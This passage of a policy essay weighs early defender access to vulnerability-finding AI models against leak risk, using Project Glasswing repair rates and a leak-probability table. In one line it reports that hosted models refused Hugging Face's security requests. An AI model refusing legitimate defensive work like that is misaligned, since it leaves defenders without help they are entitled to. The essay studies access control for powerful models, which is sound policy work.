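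Developers of open models rarely give defenders much time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported. A short hosted period lets a developer watch for unexpected uses before it gives up control. It would be of little use as a head start for defenders, who would have only an 8 per cent chance of finishing in 12 days at Commey's baseline rates. Attackers could use the hosted model too, though Moonshot could monitor them.

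### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, shows how a window of early access can work. Mozilla used the model to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6, according to Landolt and colleagues. Mozilla is close to the ideal recipient because it controls the browser's code, employs people who can test a repair, and can send updates automatically to most users.

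Many other maintainers have repaired much less. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 per cent were therefore marked as fixed. Some repairs must be missing from the ledger or counted differently, since Mozilla alone reported more than 217 repairs. But even adding all of Mozilla's repairs would raise the share to only about 9 per cent.

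By a rough calculation, this would make a window much less valuable. If the flaws in the ledger had been with their maintainers for three months on average, and 4 per cent were fixed in that time, the repair rate was about 0.17 a year, compared with 2.5 in Commey's baseline. The chance that maintainers repair a given flaw within a one-year window, before adversaries find a substitute, would then be about 10 per cent instead of 70. The true rate is probably higher, because some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, but it would have to be many times higher to reach the baseline.

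The likely bottleneck is the work that comes after a flaw is found, as the Landolt game would predict. A volunteer who receives 50 reports has to check each one, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing. A better model for finding flaws would give that volunteer more reports to handle. Money for staff, or a model that writes and tests patches well, would reduce the backlog of unrepaired flaws. The backlog is also a danger, because anyone who stole the details of thousands of these flaws could start writing exploits without having to search for flaws first.

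Anthropic's partners had roughly four months before GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting one set of browser flaws. That is less than the 24 weeks Landolt and colleagues calculated for only two flaws. The lead time was long enough for Mozilla but too short for most of the flaws in the ledger.

### How many defenders to admit

Admitting more defenders protects more software, but each of them might leak the model through a stolen password, a careless contractor or a dishonest employee. If each of *N* recipients has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

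$$1 - 0.99^N$$

The chance of at least one leak within a year is 39 per cent with 50 recipients and 78 per cent with 150. Commey's window formula leaves out leaks, but they can be added to λ because a leak is another way for adversaries to get the capability. Fifty recipients add about 0.5 a year to the baseline rate of 0.95, and 150 add about 1.5. The table shows the effect on a one-year window.

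| Recipients | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance that a given recipient deploys in time | Recipients expected to deploy in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68% | 7 |
| 50 | 39% | 62% | 31 |
| 150 | 78% | 50% | 75 |
| 500 | 99% | 30% | 148 |

A larger group protects more recipients in total, even though each one is less likely to finish in time, but it puts people outside the group at greater risk. With 150 recipients, a hospital that isn't admitted will probably face attackers who have the model before the year is over. The hospital still benefits if it runs software that the recipients have repaired. Places in the group should therefore go first to those who maintain widely shared software and can ship repairs quickly. Admitting a company that would use the model only to check its own network creates the same risk and protects far fewer people.

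Better security allows a larger group of recipients. If each recipient's risk were 0.1 per cent, 150 recipients would have a 14 per cent chance of a leak, which is lower than the chance for 20 recipients at 1 per cent each. But the risks may not be independent. If most recipients use the same login provider, one break-in there could expose them all, regardless of the group's size.

The damage from a leak depends on how defenders access the model. If they use it on the developer's servers, a thief gets a password, which the developer can cancel once it notices the unusual activity. If they have copies of the weights, a single leak has the same effect as publication. Some defenders may still want their own copy. Hugging Face used one because hosted models had refused its requests, and running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials there. A model well behind the frontier was enough for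 that investigation, so a developer could give such defenders a weaker model to keep and reserve the strongest one for supervised use.
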